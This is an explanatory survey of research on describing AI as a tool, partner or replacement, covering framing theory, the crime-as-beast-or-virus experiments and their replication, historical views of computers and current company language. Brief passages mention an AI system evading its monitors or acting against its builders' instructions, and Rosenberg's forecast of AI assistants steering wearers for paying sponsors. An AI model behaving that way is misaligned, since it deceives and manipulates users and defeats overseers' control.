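# AI as tool, partner or replacement: how the description affects responses to oversight and warnings of risk

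## What it means to frame AI as a tool, a partner or a replacement

Companies, journalists and officials commonly describe generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces text, images or code on request, as a tool that people use, a partner that works with them, or a replacement that takes over what they do. Researchers in communication, psychology and AI governance study whether the description changes whom people blame when a system fails, how much power they want regulators to have, and how they respond to warnings about the technology's dangers.

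Take a program that drafts a radiologist's report from a chest X-ray. A hospital could announce it under any of the three descriptions:

- Tool: "With the new program, our radiologists can draft a report in seconds."
- Partner: "Our radiologists now work alongside an AI colleague that drafts reports with them."
- Replacement: "The new program drafts the reports that our radiologists used to write."

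Software that drafts radiology reports can be accurately described as a tool, a colleague and a replacement at the same time. Calling it a tool leaves the radiologist in charge, and a reader will probably expect her to decide when to use it and to answer for its mistakes. Calling it a colleague suggests that it makes contributions of its own, which a radiologist might check about as closely as she checks a trusted junior's work. Calling it a replacement raises questions that the other two descriptions don't, such as who reviews the draft before it reaches the patient's doctor and what happens to the radiologists.

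*Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research on the blog Making Science Public, summarises a 2025 paper on radiology by the ethicists Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch. They argue that calling AI an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the people who should hold it, while calling it a "tool" keeps responsibility with the radiologist. Their argument is about what the words imply, and it would take an experiment to find out whether readers draw the same inference.

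### Frames, metaphors and the picture in the reader's head

A frame is a way of describing something that stresses some features and leaves others out. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice and remember. People can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and US support for the other side as the remedy. Few single sentences do all four. The hospital sentence that frames AI as a replacement barely hints at a problem, but a newspaper column with the same frame might blame the managers and call for a limit on automated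 reports.

Entman located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture, and warned that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on its audience. A person's mental model is the picture of AI they already hold. A radiologist who has spent a year correcting an AI program's drafts will not start to see it as a colleague because a press release calls it one. Researchers also cannot infer her mental model from the press release, so they have to ask. One way is to have people supply their own metaphors for AI. *Metaphors for AI* describes a study that tracked more than 12,000 such metaphors over a year in the United States.

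Tool, partner and (often) replacement are metaphor frames, which compare AI to something else. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, collected 55 such comparisons, including tool, companion, labour enhancer and labour substitute. A comparison can influence which policies people favour. Maas notes that officials who think of AI systems as "products" will find product-safety law a natural fit, even though that law may miss risks that arise while a developer is still building the system.

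A text can frame AI as a tool, partner or replacement without using those words. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, distinguish metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. A news story about how each candidate is using an issue to gain votes treats the election as a military campaign, even if it uses no military vocabulary. Similarly, a text can present AI as a partner by describing a back-and-forth between user and machine, without using the word "teammate". Anthropomorphic language, which gives AI human abilities or traits through words such as "thinks" or "decides", often accompanies the partner frame, but the two are distinct, since people also speak of tools that "learn" and rivals that "outsmart" us.

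An emphasis frame stresses a benefit or a harm of AI without comparing it to anything. "The program finds tumours earlier" and "the program misses fractures in children" are both examples. In an experiment, people who change their minds after reading an emphasis text may simply have learned something, because the text usually includes a new fact or argument. A metaphor can change only the comparison and leave the facts the same, which makes it harder to attribute a shift in opinion to new information.

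The replacement frame can be a comparison, as in "AI is your rival", or a forecast, as in "AI will take your job", which may be correct. An experiment that compares a tool text with a replacement text may therefore vary the predicted consequences along with the metaphor, in which case its result will not show which of the two caused any difference in responses.

### Oversight, warnings and two kinds of loss

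Oversight, in the broad sense that suits public opinion, means any arrangement by which people check, limit or stop AI systems, from a user's review to a regulator's powers. Specialists tend to define it more narrowly and in different ways. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes human oversight as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides it into real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting errors in one patient's AI-generated report, and systemic oversight, such as a designer watching performance over many cases and eventually retraining the system.

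*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) is stricter. It defines an overseer as someone who stands outside the normal chain of decisions and can step in when necessary. A radiologist who must approve every report would then be part of the decision, not its overseer, and if she approves the drafts without checking them, she provides no meaningful oversight at all. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also treats formal authority as insufficient. It cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, access to knowledge about the system, self-control and fitting intentions. Survey respondents who say they want "more oversight" could mean any of these things, or just oversight by a government agency.

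A risk message is a communication meant to make people aware of harm from AI or to win support for preventing it. Any message with that purpose counts, whether it uses a metaphor frame, an emphasis frame or both. An example is a leaflet urging patients to insist that a human read every scan. Patients' responses may depend on efficacy, the belief that an action, taken alone or with others, is possible and would work. A patient who thinks the hospital will ignore the request has little reason to make it. The leaflet may also provoke reactance, the urge to resist a message or rule that seems to take away a freedom, perhaps in patients who like getting their results the same afternoon.

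Many warnings about AI concern loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets a lower bar. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if the loss is not permanent.

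Loss of agency is a person's sense that they, or people in general, no longer decide what happens to them. It can occur even when people still have full control of the system. The hospital's managers may be able to switch off the X-ray program whenever they like, while a radiologist ordered to accept its drafts feels that her judgement no longer matters. A system could also evade its monitors without any user feeling less in charge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly lists risks to human autonomy separately from loss of control.

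Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writing about loss of control often leaves control itself undefined. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that people can lose this ability through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. This is close to loss of agency as a social condition, in which people can actually decide less, whether or not they notice. The overlap complicates surveys, because someone who has just spent an hour arguing with a chatbot over a refund and someone worried about runaway machines could both agree that "humans are losing control to AI."

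### How to read a framing experiment

Researchers usually test a frame with a survey experiment. They randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different text, and compare the groups' answers to the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike in other respects, such as how many people already fear AI, so a difference in average answers that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the texts.

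The control group reads a neutral text or none. Without this group, researchers who find that support for regulation differs between people who read the "tool" text and people who read the "replacement" text can't tell whether one text raised support, the other lowered it, or both. Brugman and colleagues included only studies with a non-metaphorical baseline in their meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), which excluded even the well-known experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus.

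Suppose 3,000 adults in an invented trial read about the X-ray program. One group of 1,000 reads a plain description, another reads about it as a tool, and the third reads about it as a replacement. Each person then rates, from 0 to 100, their support for giving a regulator the power to suspend the program. The average rating is 60.0 for the plain text, 60.4 for the tool text and 63.0 for the replacement text. The standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of individual answers from the average) is 25 points, which is large.

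The replacement text has an effect of 3 points. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.12, a measure called Cohen's d, which allows comparison between studies that used different scales. By convention a d of about 0.2 or less is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With groups of this size the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. The effect is probably real, then, and it is small. (Some studies report percentage points instead, the change in the share of people who agree with a statement. Those are not the same as points on a scale.)

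The tool text's effect of 0.4 points is a null result because its interval, from −1.8 to 2.6, includes zero. It is still good evidence that calling AI a tool would not cut support for regulation by three points or more. With only 50 people in each group, the interval would have run from −9.4 to 10.2, too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction. Reporting null results also corrects a bias in what gets published. In Brugman and colleagues' data, the average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

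Framing owes some of its reputation to much larger effects. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, which Entman retells, participants chose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die. Political metaphors have much smaller effects. Across 91 studies with 34,783 participants, Brugman and colleagues found an average d of 0.11, about the size of the replacement effect in the invented trial.

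### From wording to response

The case for caring which description people hear rests on a chain of four links:

frame → mental model → perceived control and blame → response to oversight and warnings

Describing AI as a tool, a partner or a replacement can change how a reader pictures it. That picture affects how much control the reader thinks people have over the system and whom the reader would blame for its errors. Those judgements affect how the reader responds to a proposed rule or a warning. Any of these steps can fail. An experienced radiologist may read that a program is a partner and keep the view of it she already had. Another reader may come to see the program as a partner but still blame the hospital for its errors. A third may blame the manufacturer but distrust government too much to want a regulator.

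Even if every step in the chain works, the final effect can be small. If each step is linear and no effect bypasses the chain, the total effect is the product of the steps. For example, if a text in the X-ray trial shifts readers' mental models by 0.4 standard deviations, and each of the two later steps passes on 0.4 of the change before it, support for the regulator moves by 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 standard deviations, or 1.6 points out of 100. A trial with 1,000 people per group would miss an effect of that size about seven times in ten, and researchers would need nearly 4,000 per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

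The evidence on political metaphors is compatible with such fading. Brugman and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 on beliefs, including blame and perceived threat, and of 0.10 on attitudes such as policy preferences. The estimate for intentions was also 0.10, but only ten studies measured them, too few to distinguish the effect from zero.

Testing whether feeling less in control makes people want more regulation is harder than testing whether the description changes their answers, because the trial randomly assigns only the description. If participants who feel less in control also want more regulation, the feeling may cause the wish, or a general dislike of AI may cause both. To find out which, researchers would have to change perceived control directly and see whether support for oversight changes. For example, they could have everyone read the same description but give only some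 participants a working off switch.

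## How a metaphor can change a judgement about policy

Linguists and psychologists have a detailed account of how a metaphor could change someone's view of a policy without any change in the facts. The best-known test of this account is a series of experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus. Another team later failed to reproduce the result, and the argument over why gives some idea of what to expect from calling AI a tool, a partner or a replacement.

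### From a comparison to a remedy

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people think in metaphors as well as speak in them. According to their conceptual metaphor theory, people understand a difficult subject (the target) by borrowing knowledge from a familiar one (the source). *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, a study of vaccine metaphors, illustrates the theory with "She shot down all my arguments", where the source is war and the target is argument. Someone who thinks of argument as war will assume the aim is to win, and may overlook the chance for both sides to learn something.

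The psychologist Dedre Gentner described the process of comparison itself in her structure-mapping theory (1983). Applied to the sentence "Crime is a virus infecting the city", it has roughly four steps:

1. The reader recalls what they know about epidemics.
2. They match the parts of an epidemic to the parts of the crime problem. Crime corresponds to the virus, residents to the people at risk, and poverty perhaps to the poor hygiene that helps a disease spread.
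3. They carry over the relations between those parts. If a virus spreads from person to person and thrives in bad conditions, crime may do so too.
4. They carry over the remedy, which is to find the source and protect people who are still healthy. For crime, that suggests better schools and more jobs.

Gentner's theory is most specific about the third step. People transfer relations between things and mostly ignore the features of the things themselves, so readers who see crime compared to a virus don't conclude that crime is microscopic. People are also more likely to transfer relations that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes, than isolated ones. Readers can therefore infer a remedy from the comparison even when the text never mentions one.

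A metaphor can fail at any of these steps. A police officer already knows a good deal about how crime spreads and has little need to compare it to an epidemic. The metaphor may also suggest more than one remedy. People often talk of "fighting" a virus, for example, which sounds closer to policing than to school reform.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how to deal with either a literal virus infecting a city or a wild beast preying on one. People who imagined the virus wanted to trace its origin, develop a vaccine and teach hygiene, while those who imagined the beast wanted to hunt it down, then cage or kill it.

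In the first experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read a short report about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other as a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood, with identical crime figures. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders, working blind, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and social reform (better schools, a stronger economy, a search for root causes). Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement and 26% reform, compared with 56% and 44% of those who read about a virus.

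A second experiment, with 253 people recruited online, varied only one word in the opening sentence, using either "beast" or "virus". Of those who read "beast", 71% proposed enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". Thibodeau and Boroditsky pointed out that their metaphors produced larger differences than political party did. Across their four online experiments, 48% of Republicans favoured enforcement, compared with 40% of everyone else.

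Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether the word "beast" might influence people simply by bringing hunting to mind, with no comparison involved. They had people supply a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. The two groups favoured enforcement almost equally, at 64% and 65%. The position of the metaphor also seemed to matter. When it came at the start of the report, 40% of readers of the beast version chose to investigate the police or prisons before giving advice, compared with 22% of readers of the virus version. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end, even though readers had seen the word moments before answering.

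Both results fit the mapping account. The report said that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could describe a town open to attack or a body open to infection, and a reader who has already seen the metaphor can interpret the phrase to match. But the evidence on the metaphor's position is much weaker than the evidence that the two metaphors led to different proposals, because it comes from two experiments with fewer than 200 people each.

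People may answer an open question with the first thing that occurs to them, and a metaphor might affect only that. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) therefore reports experiments in which people chose from a list of policies. Across three experiments with 939 participants, 42% of those who read crime described as a beast ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% of those who read it described as a virus. In two of the experiments, fewer than half of the participants could recall the metaphor, and those who had forgotten it were just as likely as those who remembered it to choose a policy that matched it.

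### A failed replication and a reply

None of those experiments had a control group that read a report without a metaphor. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added one, which read a report beginning "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without the phrases that could extend the metaphor, such as the mention of weakened defence systems. In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their policy preferences both before and after reading the text.

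Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. The first three, with about 250 people each, were too small to detect a small effect, so the fourth used 1,026. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were about enforcement. The average was 1.05 when the text called crime a beast, 1.09 when it called crime a virus and 1.10 when it used the plain word "problem". Removing the supporting phrases made no difference either. Reading about crime did change people's answers. In the Dutch experiment, the average rose from 1.16 before the text to 1.44 after it, whichever word the text used.

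Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five policies, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach, had changed its meaning. In their earlier work, raters had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but in 2014 new raters placed it at 37. Steen and colleagues had followed the older ratings, so they counted the policy as matching the beast metaphor when it now matched the virus metaphor.

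Thibodeau and Boroditsky recoded that option and added 526 new participants to the 350 people in the largest Dutch-led experiment who had read the original metaphorical texts. They then ran another experiment that avoided the disputed option by offering only two policies, more street patrols or better education. The table shows the share of each group that chose or proposed enforcement.

| Experiment | People compared | Beast | Virus |
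|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: several metaphorical phrases, open question | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: one word, open question | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013: one word, first choice from a list | 939 | 42% | 31% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014: largest experiment, first choice from a list | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: recoded data from both teams | 876 | 34% | 30% |
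| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The recoding is defensible, since it rests on what people in 2014 thought the policy meant, but the effect it recovers is fragile. If the metaphor had no effect, a gap as large as 34% to 30% would still turn up about one time in six in a sample of that size. The gap was statistically significant only in a model that adjusted for age, sex and politics, and that model implies an effect among women and almost none among men. The same researchers found no such difference between the sexes in 2011.

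The two-policy experiment is cleaner but not decisive. Its significance test compared the share of all answers that matched the metaphor, 54.4%, with an even split of 50%. Comparing the two groups directly gives a difference of 7.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 16, which includes zero.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to using "problem" as a neutral word. When people rated how severe each description made crime seem, "Crime is a problem" scored 58 out of 100, compared with 80 for the beast and 78 for the virus. Comparing either metaphor with "problem" therefore changes severity as well as metaphor, which makes it hard to tell which of the two metaphors is having the effect. The same difficulty applies to AI, where "system" or "software" may be no more neutral than "tool". But the lack of a neutral word can't explain why the beast and virus groups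 in the 2014 study gave such similar answers.

A small German replication was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, put the original study's open question to 115 students and graduates. The group that read the beast metaphor proposed enforcement more often, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction) and only after they excluded the quarter of answers that mixed both kinds of policy equally. Under the original scoring, the difference was not significant.

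The metaphors probably shift some people's answers, since the 2011 and 2013 differences are too large and consistent to be due to chance alone. The size of the shift is much less certain, and the claim that a single word can outweigh party loyalty has not held up. Thibodeau and Boroditsky themselves reported in 2015 that the metaphors moved enforcement choices by 5 to 7 percentage points, while Republicans differed from other respondents by 10 to 20.

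### What the pooled evidence adds

Researchers have tested political metaphors on many subjects besides crime. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 109 studies of two kinds. Critical discourse analysts infer how metaphors in speeches and news affect an audience, while experimenters measure the audience's responses. The two kinds of study differed on whether metaphors had effects, in which direction and how strongly, with the discourse analysts typically reporting strong effects. This may be partly because the discourse analysts studied more negative and extreme metaphors. Even so, a close reading of a text is poor evidence of what its readers thought afterwards.

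Brugman and colleagues' meta-analysis put the average effect of political metaphors at a Cohen's d of 0.11. The average was 0.04 in 55 studies that varied metaphorical words, and 0.22 in 36 studies that built a text around a metaphorical concept, such as an election as a military campaign. If the same effects held for the X-ray program, metaphorical words would move support for the regulator by 1 point out of 100, and a metaphorical concept would move it by 5.5 points.

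Brugman and colleagues offer an explanation along the lines that a thorough metaphor works better than a passing one. But some of the 0.22 may come from differences in what the stories report. A news story about campaign strategy covers the candidates' tactics where another story would cover their proposals, so its readers get different information as well as a different comparison.

Metaphorical words also had a much larger average effect on beliefs such as blame (0.27) than on attitudes such as policy preferences (0.03). If this pattern in political subjects also holds for AI, calling a program a "partner" could noticeably change whom people blame for its errors but barely change how much power they want a regulator to have.

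Two further findings suggest caution in applying these results to AI. Metaphorical concepts had about half as large an effect on topics in science and education (0.11) as on other topics (0.23). Two of the three tests for publication bias also indicated possible bias, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects, although the third test left the overall estimate at 0.11.

### When to expect an effect, and whether AI qualifies

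Results in the meta-analysis varied more than chance would produce, so some metaphors, audiences or subjects probably yield larger effects than others. The mapping account predicts the largest effects on unfamiliar subjects, because readers rely most on the metaphor to understand them. Steen and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for their own null result, since people may understand crime well enough without a metaphor. They also cite conflicting evidence on political knowledge. Some studies find framing most effective among people with little of it, and others among people who have some.

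There is slightly better evidence that metaphors have more influence on people with weak prior views. In the 2013 experiments, the beast metaphor made Democrats and Independents 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement than the virus metaphor did, while Republicans were 3 points less likely to choose it. Those experiments included too few Republicans to establish a difference between the groups, but the difference was significant once Thibodeau and Boroditsky added their earlier data. They doubt that Republicans resist framing in general, and cite work by Hardisty, Johnson and Weber in which calling a carbon charge an "offset" instead of a "tax" persuaded many Republicans to support it but had no effect on Democrats, who already did. On this view, people resist a frame when they have already made up their minds about the issue.

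The one direct test of extended metaphors, by Steen and colleagues, found that extending a metaphor did not increase its effect on policy preferences, even though each further phrase gives the reader another part to match. In two of their experiments, the extra phrases did make the metaphor easier to remember. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that metaphors repeated in public debate could shift opinion further than one word in a laboratory text. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. The averages reported by Brugman and colleagues don't test it either, because they count only the first exposure in each study.

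AI meets only some of these conditions. Many people now use generative AI, and someone who drafts letters with a chatbot every week doesn't need a comparison to know what it is good for. The same person may have no idea how a developer tests a new model, or what it would mean for a regulator to suspend one. If metaphors influence people because the subject is unfamiliar, calling AI a "tool" or a "partner" should have little effect on opinions about how useful a chatbot is and more effect on opinions about who ought to supervise its developer. This is a prediction from the theory, and the crime experiments can't confirm it.

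Prior views could also make a metaphor more or less effective. A translator who has lost work to AI, or a programmer who relies on it, may be as hard to sway as a Republican reading about crime. Views on particular rules, such as whether developers should need a licence, are likely to be weaker because fewer people have had reason to form them.

The metaphors in public talk about AI are usually brief. A headline that calls a program an "AI assistant" changes only a word or two, so it is closer to the studies with an average effect of 0.04 than to those with an average of 0.22. A trial would need nearly 10,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04. Chatbots are a partial exception, because the product itself can extend the comparison. A chatbot that replies in the first person and remembers last week's conversation keeps giving users more ways to compare it to a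 human partner, whatever the headline called it.

People certainly hear each metaphor for AI repeatedly, but they hear its rivals repeatedly too. Participants in any new experiment, including those in the control group, will already have heard AI described as a helper, a colleague and a threat to jobs, so the experiment can measure only the effect of one more exposure. A small effect could therefore occur whether years of such talk had changed opinion a great deal or hardly at all.

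## Where the three pictures came from and how common each is

Between 1949 and 1966, when computers could do very little, scientists, campaigners and officials described them as extensions of people, as their partners and as their replacements. Companies and critics make similar arguments about AI now. It is harder to establish how common each picture is among the public. The largest body of evidence, nearly 12,000 metaphors that Americans supplied in their own words, ends in August 2024.

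### Early fears of replacement

In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), the mathematician Wiener warned the head of the American car workers' union that cheap, flexible computing machines would lead to "the factory without employees". He expected them to replace labour "on the level not of energy, but of judgment". He guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers into the forces and employers rushed to fill the gap. He had refused to advise a company that wanted such machines, but he thought others would build them anyway. He suggested that the union could help to produce the machines and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea altogether, and he offered to back either course.

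The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American scholars and activists, shared Wiener's picture but reached a different conclusion. The committee argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines needed "progressively less human labor", and that a machine could already cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced. Most people got their income from a job, so fewer jobs would leave them unable to buy what the machines made. The committee rejected suggestions to slow the technology down. It wanted more automation, with an adequate income for everyone as a right.

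*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), a report by the US government's National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, took a calmer view. Its best-known line is that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes the line and judges that it proved true for the 1960s, but notes that people still dispute whether it will stay true.

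Wiener was partly right about unemployment. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of the union he had written to. Over the long run, though, automation seems to have raised overall unemployment far less than he predicted. A laid-off car worker and an economist with the national figures could have disagreed about whether machines were replacing people, each with good evidence.

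These early texts also suggest that the replacement frame has no single obvious remedy. People who imagine a beast loose in a city want to hunt it, but those who imagined machines taking over from workers disagreed about whether the answer was union ownership, suppression, or a guaranteed income combined with more machines.

### Partnership and extension

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described all three pictures in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). In older systems, which he called "mechanically extended man" after another writer, a person supplied the initiative and the machine extended the arm or the eye. In automated systems, machines had replaced most of the people, and those who remained were "there more to help than to be helped". Licklider instead wanted a close partnership in which a person could think with a computer as with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

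Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He would spend hours plotting graphs, or converting other people's measurements into a comparable form, and then see the answer in seconds. He admitted that he might not be typical. In the partnership he proposed, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between.

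Licklider didn't expect this partnership to last for ever, and thought it might end in replacement. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years" and that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. By that estimate, there would be about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

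The engineer Douglas Engelbart developed the extension idea further in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. People already extend their abilities with objects, language, methods and training, and he saw the computer as an addition to these. He aimed to improve the whole system, both the trained person and everything that person used.

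In Engelbart's example, an architect at a screen tries out a building on a steep hillside, views it from the road above, and learns from the computer that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design decision, but Engelbart calls the computer the architect's "clerk", a word for a person's job, although no human clerk appears in the scene.

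Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, compared the computer to a bicycle rather than to another person. He recalled a study of how efficiently different species travel, in which humans came about a third of the way down the list until someone tested a man on a bicycle, who "blew the condor away". A computer, he said in the version that The Marginalian (2011) reproduces, is "the equivalent of a bicycle for our minds". *A {Racing} Bicycle for the Mind* (2022) reports that the condor wasn't on the list. Jobs had been working on the analogy for years. Elmer-DeWitt (2011), in *Steve Jobs in 1980 on PCs as ‘bicycles for the mind’*, describes an early attempt at it in a presentation from about 1980, a two-page Apple advertisement that quoted the phrase, and a colleague who in 1981 ordered everyone to call the Macintosh project "Bicycle" but gave up after about a month.

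A bicycle can't choose the route or pedal itself, so it is a purer example of the tool frame than Engelbart's clerk. Later critics of the frame have focused on this lack of autonomy.

### What companies call their products

Companies that sell AI now use the language of both partnership and extension. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which businesses run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. On the product page, OpenAI invites customers to "operate AI coworkers on a single enterprise platform". In its announcement, it promises to give AI coworkers what "every effective employee knows" about a business, so that they "understand how information flows". Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) quotes the company's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, on "the power of agents as teammates".

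Not all journalists adopted the vocabulary. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Platform to Help Companies Deploy ‘AI Coworkers’* (2026) put "AI coworkers" in quotation marks and attributed the phrase to OpenAI. The reporter called the product a "tool" for automation and described the launch as part of a push to lead in "automating valuable work tasks".

OpenAI's other announcements that year have a different emphasis. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for deploying agents in customer service and internal tasks. OpenAI promised that the agents would take "approved actions" and that companies could keep improving them "without giving up control". In September, Friar (2026) opened *The Work Now Within Reach* with a sentence close to Engelbart's view: "AI is expanding what people and businesses can achieve."

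The same company sold similar technology as a coworker in February and as an expansion of human ability in September. These are one company's choices, so we can't infer from them how common each description is across the industry.

Partner words also differ in who they imply is in charge. "Copilot", Microsoft's name for many of its AI products, implies a captain, and "assistant" implies a boss, but "coworker" and "teammate" don't indicate who ranks higher. Reactions to these last two may also depend on the reader: a manager offered AI coworkers might think of extra capacity, while an employee might think of losing their job. Researchers who group all these words under "partner" could therefore average together quite different reactions.

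### Who is steering?

*Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, a 2026 paper from Microsoft's research arm, makes a philosophical case for the extension idea. Written by a Microsoft product manager and a professor at Linköping University, it starts from how people perceive things. Someone walking around a cup still sees the same cup, and words such as "round" or "larger than" record this kind of experience. A language model learns how such words relate from an enormous amount of human writing. It therefore extends understanding that people have already put into language, but it has no experience of the world to correct its output. The paper argues that this explains both why AI can be fluent on almost any subject and why it makes things up.

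The piece concludes that the most immediate risks come from flawed decisions made at scale and from systems running in badly governed settings, more than from machines with human-like intentions. It argues that safety should therefore come from layers of checks around the model, and that the builders carry a responsibility that "cannot be delegated to or shared with models". It also considers it dangerous to call AI a rival intelligence, because people who mistake it for an autonomous mind may trust it too much.

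The conclusion about responsibility is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the philosophy, because a company should answer for a dangerous product wherever the product's abilities came from. Training on human language doesn't guarantee human control either, since the system could still act against its builders' instructions. The piece also treats weakness at unfamiliar reasoning as a structural limit of AI. That is a claim about capability that better models could disprove, and the origin of the training material can't settle it.

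Louis Rosenberg (2026), a virtual reality pioneer and chief scientist at Unanimous AI, thinks the tool frame hides the main danger and calls the phrase "AI is just a tool" naive. A tool amplifies a person's effort, as a bicycle does, while the person stays in control. Rosenberg expects conversational AI in glasses and earbuds to work differently. The device would monitor what its wearer does, offer advice, monitor the reaction and adjust its next advice. This creates a feedback loop around the person, and Rosenberg calls such a device a prosthetic.

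Rosenberg argues that the wearer of such a prosthetic may not know who is in control. It could be the wearer, the agent, the company that deployed it or a sponsor who has paid for influence. Friendly names such as "copilot" and "personal coach" would make this harder to notice. He wants rules against AI that uses such a loop to talk people into things they didn't ask for help with, with narrow exceptions for health and education. He also wants agents to disclose when they speak for a third party, though he would prefer a ban on conversational advertising.

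His essay is a forecast, with no measurements of how far such devices would change anyone's mind. The distinction is still useful because a device can increase what people are able to do while also influencing what they want to do, and the word "extension" doesn't distinguish the two. Licklider had seen part of the difficulty in 1960, when he predicted that human and machine contributions would often blend too completely to separate neatly.

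However, the prosthetic metaphor is no clearer than the bicycle one. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* lists "cognitive prosthesis" among the images that make AI seem powerful but controllable, on the grounds that people can take a prosthetic off. Rosenberg uses the same image to argue that people are losing control. Readers who focus on a prosthetic being removable will reach the opposite conclusion from those who focus on its closeness to the body.

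### The metaphors of political debate

Politicians and lobbyists often argue about AI in other terms. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024) reports on a year-long project with the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. Stone assembled more than 300,000 words about AI from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, many of them from committee hearings. The speakers were political leaders, legislators, civil servants, industry representatives, advocates and academics. To include the public, he used social media comments on the same proceedings.

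Stone coded the metaphors into what he calls narrative frames, each of which implies who is doing what, why and how. In *Narrative Frames* (2026), he derived 49 frames by sorting 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a linguistic database, into themes and comparing these with 82 earlier studies. His 2024 talk counted 22 frames with 48 subtypes, so the categories have changed somewhat since he described the findings.

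Four frames dominated the sample:

- Race: companies or countries compete for a prize, and rules exist to keep the contest fair. Industry speakers favoured this frame.
- Journey: everyone is making progress along a path, often with no stated destination. Civil servants used it most consistently.
- War: something valuable is under attack. Advocates, academics, legislators and the public all used it.
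- Building: people work together from a plan and need strong foundations. Political leaders often used it, along with journey and war.

Tool, partner and replacement are not among the four frames, but there is some overlap. Legislators and the public used a "machine" frame, which is close to the tool frame, and the fear of replacement appeared in the war frame when advocates cast AI as an enemy that would take people's jobs. A speaker can also combine the two sets of metaphors, for example by saying that a country must win the race to build better tools.

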